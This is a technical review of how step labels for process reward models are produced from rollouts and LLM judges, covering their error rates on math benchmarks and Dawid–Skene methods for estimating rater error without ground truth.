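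Wang and colleagues found something similar when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at K = 4 and less accurate at larger K. They attributed the decline to false acceptances. With 160 steps, the standard error of the accuracy is nearly three percentage points, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but its direction is the one expected from the arithmetic.

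### Right answers with wrong steps behind them

Solutions that contain a mistake but still end in the right answer are especially hard to label with this method. If the completer is the model that wrote the solution, with the same sampling settings, it has already reached the right answer once from every step, including the wrong ones, so p is above zero for all of them. With enough continuations, every step gets a hard label of correct. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes these solutions as a kind of noise that rollouts cannot handle effectively.

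These hidden errors are much more common in solutions to harder problems. Zheng and colleagues found them in 3.5% of right-answer solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. None of the twelve models that wrote the solutions was notably worse than the others. A rollout dataset built from grade-school problems therefore contains few hidden errors, while a third to a half of the right-answer solutions in one built from Olympiad problems may have them.

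Solutions with a wrong final answer usually cause a milder problem. Once the last step has stated the wrong answer, continuations tend to repeat it, so the hard label nearly always changes to "wrong" at some step, but that may not be the right step.

### Comparisons with human labels

Xie and colleagues checked hard rollout labels against human labels on part of the PRM800K test set, using seven Qwen2.5 completers with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged only from 0.610 to 0.665. Two maths-trained models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, tied for the highest accuracy, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.631.

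The paper's F1 scores, which range from 0.521 to 0.698, suggest that the seven completers don't all make the same mistakes. If we know which class F1 treats as positive, accuracy and F1 together determine how many wrong steps a completer caught and how many correct steps it passed. The positive class here must be the wrong steps, because the paper also reports scores after a correction that can only turn "correct" labels into "wrong" ones, and those scores are inconsistent with correct steps being the positive class. The resulting counts imply that between 45% and 59% of the steps were wrong. The error rates in the table are estimates that assume an even split between correct and wrong steps.

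| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 20% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 | 58% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 | 55% | 19% |

A different split would change the rates but not the order of the completers. The smallest model rejects about half of the correct steps and the largest accepts more than half of the wrong ones, yet their accuracies differ by less than three percentage points. Changing the completer mostly lowered one error rate while raising the other. Size alone doesn't explain this trade-off, since the general-purpose models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters have nearly the same error rates, while the maths-trained 7-billion-parameter model differs from both. With an even split, J lies between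 0.22 and 0.33 for all seven completers, so the labels are only weakly informative about correctness.

One of the paper's examples shows how a false acceptance can arise. A solution factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime. A continuation that corrects this error by factoring 481 as 13 × 37 can still find the largest prime factor and reach the right answer. That success then counts as evidence that the original step was correct.

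Other studies did find better labels with stronger completers. *Athena* (2025), which covers reasoning about images as well as text, reports that labels were 78.2% accurate with a weak completer and 83.4% accurate with a strong one, on a sample of 50 queries. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave soft labels closer to the human ones, and that a completer did markedly worse when its training data left out the questions it was labelling. These results are compatible with Xie's. A weak completer often fails to reach the right answer from a correct step, so strengthening it mainly reduces the number of correct steps labelled wrong. A completer that already solves most of the problems makes few such errors, and strengthening it further mainly helps it reach the right answer despite a wrong step, which is then labelled correct.

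The accuracies aren't comparable across these studies because base rates and problem difficulty differ. Gan and colleagues inspected 450 step labels from 150 examples of test-writing and corrected 46 of them (10.2%), but this may understate the error in rollout labels. Their pipeline keeps a solution only if the rollout labels and a model judge agree on every step, which happened for 42% of solutions. If the inspected labels came from that pipeline, 10.2% is the error left after filtering. The inspectors also corrected existing labels rather than labelling from scratch, which tends to leave some mistakes in place.

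### Reasoning models as completers

Most completers in these comparisons are ordinary instruction-following models. Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought in which they can check and revise their work before answering. This makes them better at solving problems, but it should also raise their false acceptance rate as completers.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models recover when they continue from reasoning that contains one inserted arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6. Qwen3-4B corrected its reasoning in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH cases. In another 20.1% of GSM8K cases and 10.8% of MATH cases, its written reasoning still reached a wrong conclusion but its final answer was right. Three DeepSeek-R1 models explicitly corrected fewer than 6% of the GSM8K errors but answered correctly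 anyway in 55% to 78% of cases. Searching continuations for explicit self-correction will miss recoveries that don't appear in the written reasoning.

Used as a completer with one continuation per step, Qwen3-4B would therefore have accepted about 63% of the planted errors on GSM8K and 93% on MATH. With eight continuations, the hard label would accept at least these shares. On GSM8K, the share would stay at 63% if the model always recovered on some problems and never on others, but the label would accept nearly all of the errors if the chance of recovery were the same for every problem.

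Planted errors are probably easier to repair than natural ones. When Phan and colleagues did not alter the reasoning, a wrong conclusion rarely led to a right answer. This happened most often with the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K, on 1.9% of all problems, or about 11% of those where its reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion. These counts exclude natural mistakes that a model fixed before it finished reasoning, so they understate recovery. But a model is probably better at detecting a slip it would never make than one that comes from its own misreading of the problem. A completer may therefore recover from another model's mistakes more often than from its own.

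*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) studied natural errors and found that, on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models reached the right answer after a detected failure two to three times as often as instruction-following models did. Reasoning models recovered 23.0% of the time on a set of visual puzzles. If every wrong step had that chance of recovery, a rule that accepts a step when any of eight continuations succeeds would accept 88% of wrong steps. Instruction-following models recovered more often on LogiQA2, which the paper describes as a pattern-matching task, so continuations from reasoning models may not lead to more wrong steps being accepted on every task.

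Training can also change a completer's labels directly. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models to continue from the openings of failed solutions, which improves their recovery from early mistakes. If one of these models replaced its predecessor as the completer, it would label as "correct" some wrong steps that its predecessor had labeled "wrong". None of these three studies compared rollout labels with human ones, so the expected rise in false acceptances is inferred from recovery rates.

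### Where the errors fall

Ding and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of where rollout labels go wrong. They ran four completers, with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the ProcessBench solutions and sampled eight continuations per step. They took the first step with no successful continuations as the completer's estimate of where the first error was, and compared it with the experts' choice. The share of noisy samples was 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on single steps may be much higher, as with the ProcessBench task itself.

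The team related these mistakes to the completer's success rate on the whole problem, which they call self-confidence. They estimated it from sixteen attempts that started without any of the solution's steps. Despite its name, the measure does not use the model's stated confidence.

Early detection means that the completer places the first error before its true position, or finds an error in a flawless solution. These cases were concentrated on problems with low self-confidence, where the completer often fails even from a correct start. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the same behaviour in an experiment that cut failed solutions just before their first invalid segment and sampled new continuations. Some solutions recovered, but for others every continuation failed, so a hard label would mark the last retained segment "wrong" even though it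 was valid. Early detection is also more likely in long solutions, which offer more chances of a false rejection.

Late detection means the completer keeps reaching the correct answer for a while after the true error. These cases were concentrated on problems with high self-confidence for Qwen, the more capable model, and were spread more evenly for Llama. On high-confidence problems, the estimated error position was usually close to the true one but tended to be late.

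This pattern makes sense if recovery gets harder as later steps build on the mistake. Suppose the completer's chance of success is 0.2 at the wrong step, 0.1 one step later, 0.05 after that, and then zero. Sampling eight continuations per step then always detects an error, but places it at the right step only 17% of the time. It places the error one step late 36% of the time, two steps late 31% and three steps late 16%.

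*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found a steeper decline in a reasoning model. Qwen3-4B continued its own failed solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, sixteen times from each of ten evenly spaced points. In the solutions shown, the success rate was high from the early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The drop shows where recovery becomes difficult for that model, which may be well after the first mistake.

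In the SCAN measurements, high-confidence problems had less noise overall, and solutions to them that the completer passed in full were less likely to contain a hidden error. Part of this is probably a base-rate effect, since problems that are easy for models also produce fewer right answers from flawed reasoning. The results therefore don't show that the completer is better at catching the errors that do occur. Ding and colleagues expect the best labels when the completer's ability matches the problem's difficulty, so that it neither repairs almost every mistake nor fails regardless of the steps it starts from.

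A single pair of error rates therefore describes a completer poorly. The same model can mostly make false rejections on one problem and false acceptances on another, and its error rate also changes from step to step within a solution. Statisticians call this instance-dependent noise, because the error rate depends on the item's content as well as its true class. The mistakes also tend to cluster. A completer that detects an error three steps late has wrongly accepted three steps in a row, in the part of the solution where accurate labels matter most for teaching a PRM to recognize a first mistake.

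## How reliable are language models as judges of single steps?

A model judge reads the step itself, so its label depends on whether it recognises a mistake, not on whether a completer can still reach the right answer. Most models tested in 2024 were unreliable at this beyond school mathematics. The strongest models of 2026 find most errors in competition-level solutions, but their error rates on recent Olympiad-level problems still average 14% to 19%.

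### Ways of asking for a label

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had each model critique the whole solution in one call and then give the position of the first error. Every step before that error counts as correct.

A judge can also examine one step per call. In the version that *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes, the judge sees the problem and the solution up to the current step, reasons about that step, and ends with "1" for correct or "0" for wrong. The model's raw scores for these two tokens, ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, also provide a graded label:

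s = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ₁))

ProcessBench solutions average 7.56 steps, so judging every step separately uses about as much compute as eight votes on the whole solution. The table gives average F1 scores for three reasoning models.

| Judge | One pass | One pass, eight votes | One call per step | One call per step, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
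| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Separate calls helped more than voting, though only slightly more for the larger DeepSeek model. Combining the two helped most, but it multiplies the number of calls.

Voting takes a judge's most frequent answer over several attempts, so it removes occasional mistakes but reinforces frequent ones. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, eight votes raised the average F1 of QwQ-32B-Preview from 49.1 to 71.5. But for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, voting lowered the share of error-free GSM8K solutions it accepted from 66.3% to 33.2%. Votes from the same judge are also correlated, which limits how much voting can help.

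Judges that produce training labels are often given information that the ProcessBench prompt leaves out. Kim and colleagues gave their judge the true answer to each question. *ExComm* (2026) gives its judge a full reference solution, because the aim is an accurate critique rather than a test of the judge. That judge also reports whether a later step repairs each error. A reference helps when the judge couldn't have solved the problem alone, but it may also make the judge more likely to accept bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

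*GPRM* (2026) describes a judge whose input also includes the steps after the current one and its own verdicts on earlier steps. It checks whether later steps make reasonable use of the current step, whether the step still helps solve the problem, and whether its logic and calculations are correct. A valid step that doesn't help solve the problem could fail this test, so the label mixes correctness with usefulness.

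### ProcessBench in 2024 and 2026

In Zheng and colleagues' original results, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct passed 91% to 97% of the error-free solutions across the benchmark's four parts but located the error in only 37% to 63% of the flawed ones. Some smaller models accepted too many flawed solutions, while others rejected too many error-free ones. The table's results for open models come from a vote over eight answers, while GPT-4o and o1-mini answered once.

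| Judge | GSM8K: flawless passed | GSM8K: error located | Omni-MATH: flawless passed | Omni-MATH: error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 44.4% | 0.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 100.0% | 15.5% | 88.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.9% | 62.8% | 90.9% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 45.2% |
| o1-mini | 97.9% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 74.8% |

The small Llama model reported errors in nearly every solution, while the small Qwen mathematics model reported them in very few. Only o1-mini, a reasoning model, did well on both correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, with an average F1 of 87.9.

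Judges locate some errors by luck. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a rule using only a step's position finds the first error in 19% of flawed GSM8K solutions and 23% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Two small judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, found about half of the GSM8K errors but only a third of the Omni-MATH errors, where they beat the positional rule by roughly ten points.

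*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent comparison, testing four commercial models on several benchmarks. The paper also introduces a new benchmark, LeanPRM-Bench, built from 200 proofs, half of them flawed. A language model wrote each step twice, once in ordinary prose and once in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The first step that Lean rejects marks the first error. The table includes two 4-billion-parameter judges trained for the paper, one on PRM800K's human labels and one on labels from Lean.

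| Judge | ProcessBench, average F1 | Hard2Verify, whole solutions | PRMBench, first error | LeanPRM-Bench, all steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 48.6 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 48.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 47.1 | 75.3 |
| 4B judge, human labels | 83.0 | 63.1 | 43.3 | 60.3 |
| 4B judge, Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 47.4 | 74.7 |

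The Hard2Verify column is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions, and doesn't require it to locate the error.

Ordinary commercial models have become much better at finding errors. A judge with an average F1 of 84.9 must locate at least 74% of the errors, averaged over the four portions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located 46%.

None of the 2026 models matched o1-mini's 87.9 on ProcessBench, but judges haven't necessarily got worse. The two teams used different prompts, and ProcessBench no longer separates strong judges from weaker ones. The 4B judge with human labels beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ProcessBench but trailed it by 22 points on Hard2Verify. ProcessBench scores now seem to depend partly on how closely a judge's idea of an error matches the annotators'. The annotators counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity, whereas Lean's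 labels can be stricter. Disagreements among the annotators probably limit the scores too.

On PRMBench, where GPT-4o inserted the errors, the commercial models all scored between 47 and 49, and an untrained Qwen3-4B scored 42.5. That range is suspiciously narrow for models of such different ability, and here too the benchmark's labels may explain much of it.

### The mistakes judges make

A fluent wrong step can look like a standard fact. One ProcessBench problem is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. One solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then infers from cosine's symmetry about 180° that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The symmetry is real, but the formula has the wrong sign. QwQ-32B-Preview caught the mistake by trying θ = 30°. A judge that only checks whether the step resembles a familiar identity could easily pass it.

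The benchmark scores can't show how often fluency is to blame, because ProcessBench doesn't vary a step's wording while keeping its mathematics fixed.

Judges also reject sound steps, and in 2024 they often did so on hard problems. GPT-4o wrongly found errors in 42% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions and 34% of the error-free Omni-MATH ones. Judges are likely to reject terse steps wrongly, because a judge that can't fill in an omitted line may treat the omission as an error. Strictness also depends on the standard a judge has learned. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' Lean-trained judge did better than its counterpart trained on human labels on Hard2Verify, where steps must be fully justified, but worse on ProcessBench, which doesn't require this.

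Judging step by step seems to make a model stricter. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* used the same models to predict whether final answers were right, judging either step by step or the answer as a whole. The step-by-step judges accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, giving them higher precision and lower recall. One would expect this if every extra verdict is another chance of a false rejection.

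A right final answer could also lead a judge to accept flawed steps before it. Of the 759 flawed solutions in Omni-MATH, 259 reach the right final answer. A judge that accepted all 259 could locate at most the other 500 errors, or 66%. Since o1-mini located 74.8%, it must have found the error in at least 68 of the 259. It could still be strongly biased toward accepting solutions with right answers, and the weaker judges score too low for this calculation to limit how biased they could be. ProcessBench records whether each final answer is right, so comparing accuracy on flawed solutions with right and wrong answers would measure the effect directly, but Zheng and colleagues' results tables don't separate the two groups.

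### What people found when they checked the labels

Yang and colleagues had people with bachelor's or graduate degrees check the labels that three language models gave to steps in long, self-correcting solutions. The checkers saw the correct answer and the model's explanation, and approved a label only if both the verdict and the explanation were reasonable. They approved 66.8% of GPT-4o's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 96.3% of o1's. Requiring a good explanation lowers these figures, since a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, but showing the explanation may raise them, because a plausible argument can persuade a tired checker.

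Wrong steps were probably not rare in this test set, which limits how high a false acceptance rate these overall accuracies could hide. One PRM tested on the same set accepted 99.4% of the correct steps, but only 61.3% of the steps it accepted were correct. Unless that PRM was worse than chance, at least 39% of the steps were wrong. With that many wrong steps, o1's false acceptance rate would be at most about 10%, even if all its mistakes were false acceptances.

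Checks of whole-proof verdicts give more varied results. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), agreement between people and a model's verdicts ranged from 62% to 100% across combinations of problem set and model. In the worst batch, Putnam undergraduate competition problems paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, people agreed with 13 of 19 positive verdicts and 2 of 5 negative ones. The same problems paired with DeepSeek-R1 produced no disagreements. The individual percentages are rough because each batch had so few proofs, but the results of an audit of one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

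### Verifiers that write a critique first

Most of the judges discussed so far are general models with a suitable prompt, but developers can also train a model to write a critique and then give a verdict. The best-known example is the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which assesses proofs without a reference solution. It lists the problems it finds and then scores the whole proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. It doesn't label single steps, though its critique may identify specific steps.

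Mathematicians scored a first set of model-written proofs, and the verifier received a reward for matching their scores. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided the output has the right format. But a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right low score receives full reward even if the problems it lists don't exist.

To close the loophole, the team added what it calls meta-verification. Experts graded a sample of the critiques, and the team used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the problems listed in a critique are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward then became the product of its format, score and critique-quality rewards. The average quality of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at predicting scores stayed the same. But both quality figures came from the meta-verifier, so they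 partly show that the verifier learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

The two models can also label new proofs without people:

1. The verifier writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a problem, the meta-verifier gives m assessments, and the critique stands if a majority confirm it.
3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
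4. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets a 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

This is roughly the reverse of a hard rollout label, which accepts a step after a single success. Here a few confirmed objections are enough to mark a proof down, so more critiques mean fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. If one critique in ten of a sound proof raises a spurious objection, 64 critiques will almost certainly produce at least one. If the meta-verifier wrongly confirms a tenth of these objections, and all carry the same score, then with k = 2 the procedure labels the proof sound 53% of the time, sets it aside 34% of the time and wrongly marks it down 13% of the time. The second-level check therefore prevents many false rejections. But if the verifier cannot detect a certain kind of error, it will miss it in all 64 critiques, and the proof will get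 a 1.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found good agreement with experts, but give no figure. The finished system's results are better evidence. It searched for proofs that passed all 64 verification attempts, and experts who graded its best proofs gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The verifier was evidently good enough to guide that search, though the score is little evidence of its error rate on ordinary flawed proofs. The team also found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

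Later projects have adapted the second-level check. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training a Nemotron model for Olympiad mathematics, uses a very similar meta-verification prompt to create training examples but not when running the finished model. *AdvancedMathBench* gives the checker experts' step labels and tells it to compare the critique with them instead of grading the proof again. This makes invented errors easier to catch but works only for proofs that experts have already labelled.

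Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained judges that also reason in writing first, but then label every step. For a flawed proof, the main part of a judge's reward is the share of correct steps it accepts multiplied by the share of wrong steps it rejects. If the proof contains both kinds of step, a judge that labels every step the same gets zero for this part.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

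On LeanPRM-Bench, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. These 26 make up roughly half to two-thirds of the proofs each model mislabelled. If the models made mistakes independently at their average error rates, the expected number of proofs mislabelled by all four would be less than one.

Some of these failures may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. When the team had Claude Opus 5 check a sample of its data without seeing the labels, the model disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled flawed. The team then removed the kinds of failure that mostly reflected faulty Lean code. Even in the two largest categories it kept, Opus 5 considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound, and the team thinks most of those 13 really are correct. If similar labels remain in the benchmark, four good judges would all be marked wrong on them.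 No human has adjudicated the 26 cases, so it remains uncertain how much the judges' errors really overlap.

There is more evidence about final answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve the same problems independently and counted how often all four gave the same wrong final answer. This happened on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 4.0% of OlympiadBench problems and 3.0% of questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. It happened on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten choices per question.

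Liu then used the panel's most common answer to choose among twelve solutions by Qwen3-235B. On OlympiadBench the panel's choice was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a majority vote among the twelve solutions and 62.2% when one model scored its own candidates. Against four trained verifiers, including two PRMs, the panel tied with the best on MATH-500 and beat them all on GPQA, which lies outside the mathematics they were trained on. The panel had the advantage of three extra strong models, but variety also seems to matter, since four different models did better than 32 samples from one.

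This result doesn't carry over directly to step labels. Liu's models never read the candidate solutions, so their agreement can't reveal a faulty argument that reaches the right answer. The method also relies on wrong answers differing from one another, as they usually do when the answer can be any number. But a step label has only two values, so two judges that are both wrong about a step always agree.

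## How can error rates be estimated from agreement alone?

If three or more raters label thousands of steps and make their mistakes independently, the pattern of their agreements determines how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. Agreement on a single step proves little, because two raters who agree may both be wrong. The method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), a medical statistics paper about estimating the error rates of people compiling patient records when nobody knew the patients' true answers.

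### The Dawid–Skene model

The model is a latent-class model, which means that it treats each step's true label as unobserved. It has three parts. The base rate π is the probability that a step is correct. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each vote for each true label. With two labels, the matrix contains only the rater's false acceptance rate a and false rejection rate r:

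| | Votes "correct" | Votes "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Step is correct | 1 − r | r |
| Step is wrong | a | 1 − a |

The third part is conditional independence, the assumption that once the true label is fixed, one rater's mistake says nothing about another's.

Let vᵢₙ be 1 if rater i accepts step n and 0 otherwise. If the step is correct, the probability of all its votes is

Aₙ = ∏ᵢ (1 − rᵢ)^vᵢₙ · rᵢ^(1 − vᵢₙ)

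and if it is wrong, the probability is

Bₙ = ∏ᵢ aᵢ^vᵢₙ · (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − vᵢₙ)

Since the true label is hidden, the likelihood adds the two possibilities for each step and multiplies over steps:

L = ∏ₙ [ π Aₙ + (1 − π) Bₙ ]

The best estimates of π and the error rates are the values that make L largest. Dawid and Skene find them with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the error rates:

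1. Give each step a starting probability qₙ of being correct, such as the share of raters who accept it.
2. Estimate the rates as if qₙ were a fractional count. The base rate is the average of qₙ, rater i's false acceptance rate is Σₙ(1 − qₙ)vᵢₙ / Σₙ(1 − qₙ), and the false rejection rate is Σₙqₙ(1 − vᵢₙ) / Σₙqₙ.
3. Use these rates to update every step's probability by Bayes' rule: qₙ = πAₙ / (πAₙ + (1 − π)Bₙ).
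4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 80% of steps are correct and three raters label them. Rater A has a false acceptance rate of 0.15 and a false rejection rate of 0.05, so its acceptance gap J is 0.8. Rater B's rates are 0.2 and 0.1 (J = 0.7), and rater C's are 0.4 and 0.1 (J = 0.5). The table gives the expected votes on 1,000 steps and the probability that each kind of step is correct.

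| Accepted by | Steps | Probability correct |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 618 | 99.6% |
| A and B | 72 | 95% |
| A and C | 78 | 88% |
| B and C | 46 | 70% |
| A only | 22 | 35% |
| B only | 24 | 15% |
| C only | 58 | 6% |
| Nobody | 82 | 0.5% |

The algorithm uses only the first two columns. Starting from vote shares, it estimates A's gap as 0.63 after one round, 0.70 after two and 0.73 after three, approaching 0.8. Dawid and Skene's description of the procedure as "slow but sure" overstates its reliability, because the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the best one. Running it from several starting points is a sensible precaution.

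In this example, accepting every step with a probability above 50% gives the same labels as a majority vote, and 95.6% of them are right. The model also estimates each rater's error rates and gives a graded confidence in each label. Its labels start to differ from the majority vote when raters vary more in quality or when there are more of them.

These probabilities depend on the base rate, π. *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives a version of the algorithm for model judges that leaves π out, which amounts to assuming that half of the items are correct. Under that assumption and with the error rates above, a step that only A rejects would have a 37% probability of being correct instead of 70%, so its label would change to "wrong".

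### Why three raters are enough

Three raters can produce eight patterns of votes. The frequencies of those patterns add up to one, so only seven are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater, and the base rate. With two raters, there would be only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

Counting equations doesn't prove that they have a solution, but in this case we can write it down. Let z be 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. A rater's vote is then

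vᵢ = aᵢ + Jᵢz + noise

where the noise averages zero for both kinds of step. Under conditional independence, the noise in one rater's votes is unrelated to the noise in another's, so two raters' votes vary together only because both depend on z. The variance of z is π(1 − π), which gives

Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ) = π(1 − π) Jᵢ Jⱼ

In the example π(1 − π) is 0.16, so the covariances are 0.0896 for A and B, 0.064 for A and C, and 0.056 for B and C. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third cancels the other raters' gaps:

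0.0896 × 0.064 / 0.056 = 0.1024 = π(1 − π) J_A²

If we know that the base rate is 0.8, dividing by 0.16 gives 0.64, and the square root is A's gap of 0.8.

If we don't know the base rate, we can get it from all three raters together. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the third central moment, which is the average product of the three raters' deviations from their own means:

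T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) J_A J_B J_C

Here T is −0.02688. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels the gaps and leaves (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)), which equals 2.25, so π is either 0.8 or 0.2. If the gaps are positive, the negative sign of T means that more than half of the steps are correct, so the base rate is 0.8.

The last stage separates the two error rates. A rater accepts a share of steps equal to a + πJ. Rater A accepts 79% of them, so its false acceptance rate is 0.79 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.15, and its false rejection rate is 1 − 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.05. The acceptance share alone is a poor guide to quality, because Rater C, the worst of the three, accepts 80% of steps, exactly the share that are correct.

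*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) describes a simpler "triplet" method that estimates accuracy but not the two error rates. It codes votes as +1 and −1 and combines the average products of three sources' votes in much the same way. In the example, it would estimate the accuracies at 93.1%, 88.3% and 85.0%, close to the true 93%, 88% and 84%. But it wouldn't show that C accepts 40% of wrong steps, which is what someone training a PRM most needs to know.

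### How many steps the estimates need

With real data, we estimate the covariances from a finite number of steps. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the errors in their estimates shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of items, and that no method can make the error in the base rate shrink faster, even with the true labels. With 1,000 independent steps, each covariance in the example has a standard error of about 0.007, or 8% to 12% of its value.

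Estimating weak raters' error rates takes much more data. The rollout labels that Xie and colleagues checked had gaps between about 0.22 and 0.33. Three independent raters with gaps of 0.3 and a base rate of 0.5 would have covariances of only 0.0225. With 1,000 steps, the standard error would be 0.008, more than a third of the covariance. Reducing it to a tenth of the covariance would take about 12,000 steps. Dividing by such uncertain covariances can produce impossible estimates, such as a gap above 1.

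The gap also limits how well the model can label individual items, however many there are. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of seven model judges that decided whether an answer matched a reference. Across 42 combinations of settings, the size of the gap had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how well a latent-class model recovered the true labels. They also prove that three ratings from a single judge can identify its error rates if the ratings are independent given the true label, but repeated ratings from one judge usually aren't.

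### Swapping "correct" and "wrong"

A second solution fits the example's votes equally well. In it, only 20% of steps are correct, and rater A accepts 95% of wrong steps and rejects 85% of correct ones. Rater A's gap is then −0.8, and the other gaps also change sign. Every vote pattern has the same probability as before because the two solutions differ only in which class is called correct, so more votes can't help to choose between them.

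Agreement alone can't settle this, so Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the raters are better than random, meaning that they have a positive J. Zhang and Martinez, who have only one judge, require its J to be positive. A positive J is a weaker requirement than having both error rates below 50%. In one setting, Zhang and Martinez's smallest judge accepted 78.6% of the wrong answers, but it accepted correct answers slightly more often, so its J was 0.09. A majority vote over that judge's ratings would accept most wrong answers, but the latent-class model can in principle still use those ratings.

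For step labels, the assumption is usually safe on ordinary material. It is least safe on solutions selected for being deceptive, such as those with wrong answers that an earlier PRM scored highly. Known final answers provide some protection, because an estimate is probably the swapped one if it implies that nearly all wrong-answer solutions have no incorrect steps.

### Difficulty, joint training and priors

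The basic model gives each rater the same error rates on every step, which is unrealistic. A judge that never misses an arithmetic slip may accept half of the invalid inequalities it sees. Whitehill, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added item difficulty. Their model, called GLAD, gives labeller i an ability αᵢ and item n an easiness βₙ, which is always positive:

probability that labeller i is right about item n = σ(αᵢβₙ)

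where σ is the logistic function. A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, and 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1. The hardest possible item therefore turns a competent labeller into a coin-flipper. The model has no place for a step that misleads competent labellers, such as a false identity that looks like a familiar one. It also uses one ability where step labels call for two error rates.

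Another way to allow for difficulty is to let the error rates depend on something observable, as Zhang and Martinez do in an extension of their model. For rollout labels, an obvious choice is the completer's success rate on the whole problem, which Ding and colleagues found to be related to both early and late detection of errors.

Joint training estimates the raters' error rates and trains the PRM at the same time. It replaces the constant π in the likelihood with the PRM's prediction for each step. On each iteration, the EM algorithm combines this prediction with the votes to get qₙ, then uses qₙ to re-estimate the error rates and as a soft target for training the PRM. For a step that only rater A rejects, qₙ is 0.37 if the PRM gives the step a probability of 0.5, and 0.92 if the PRM gives it 0.95.

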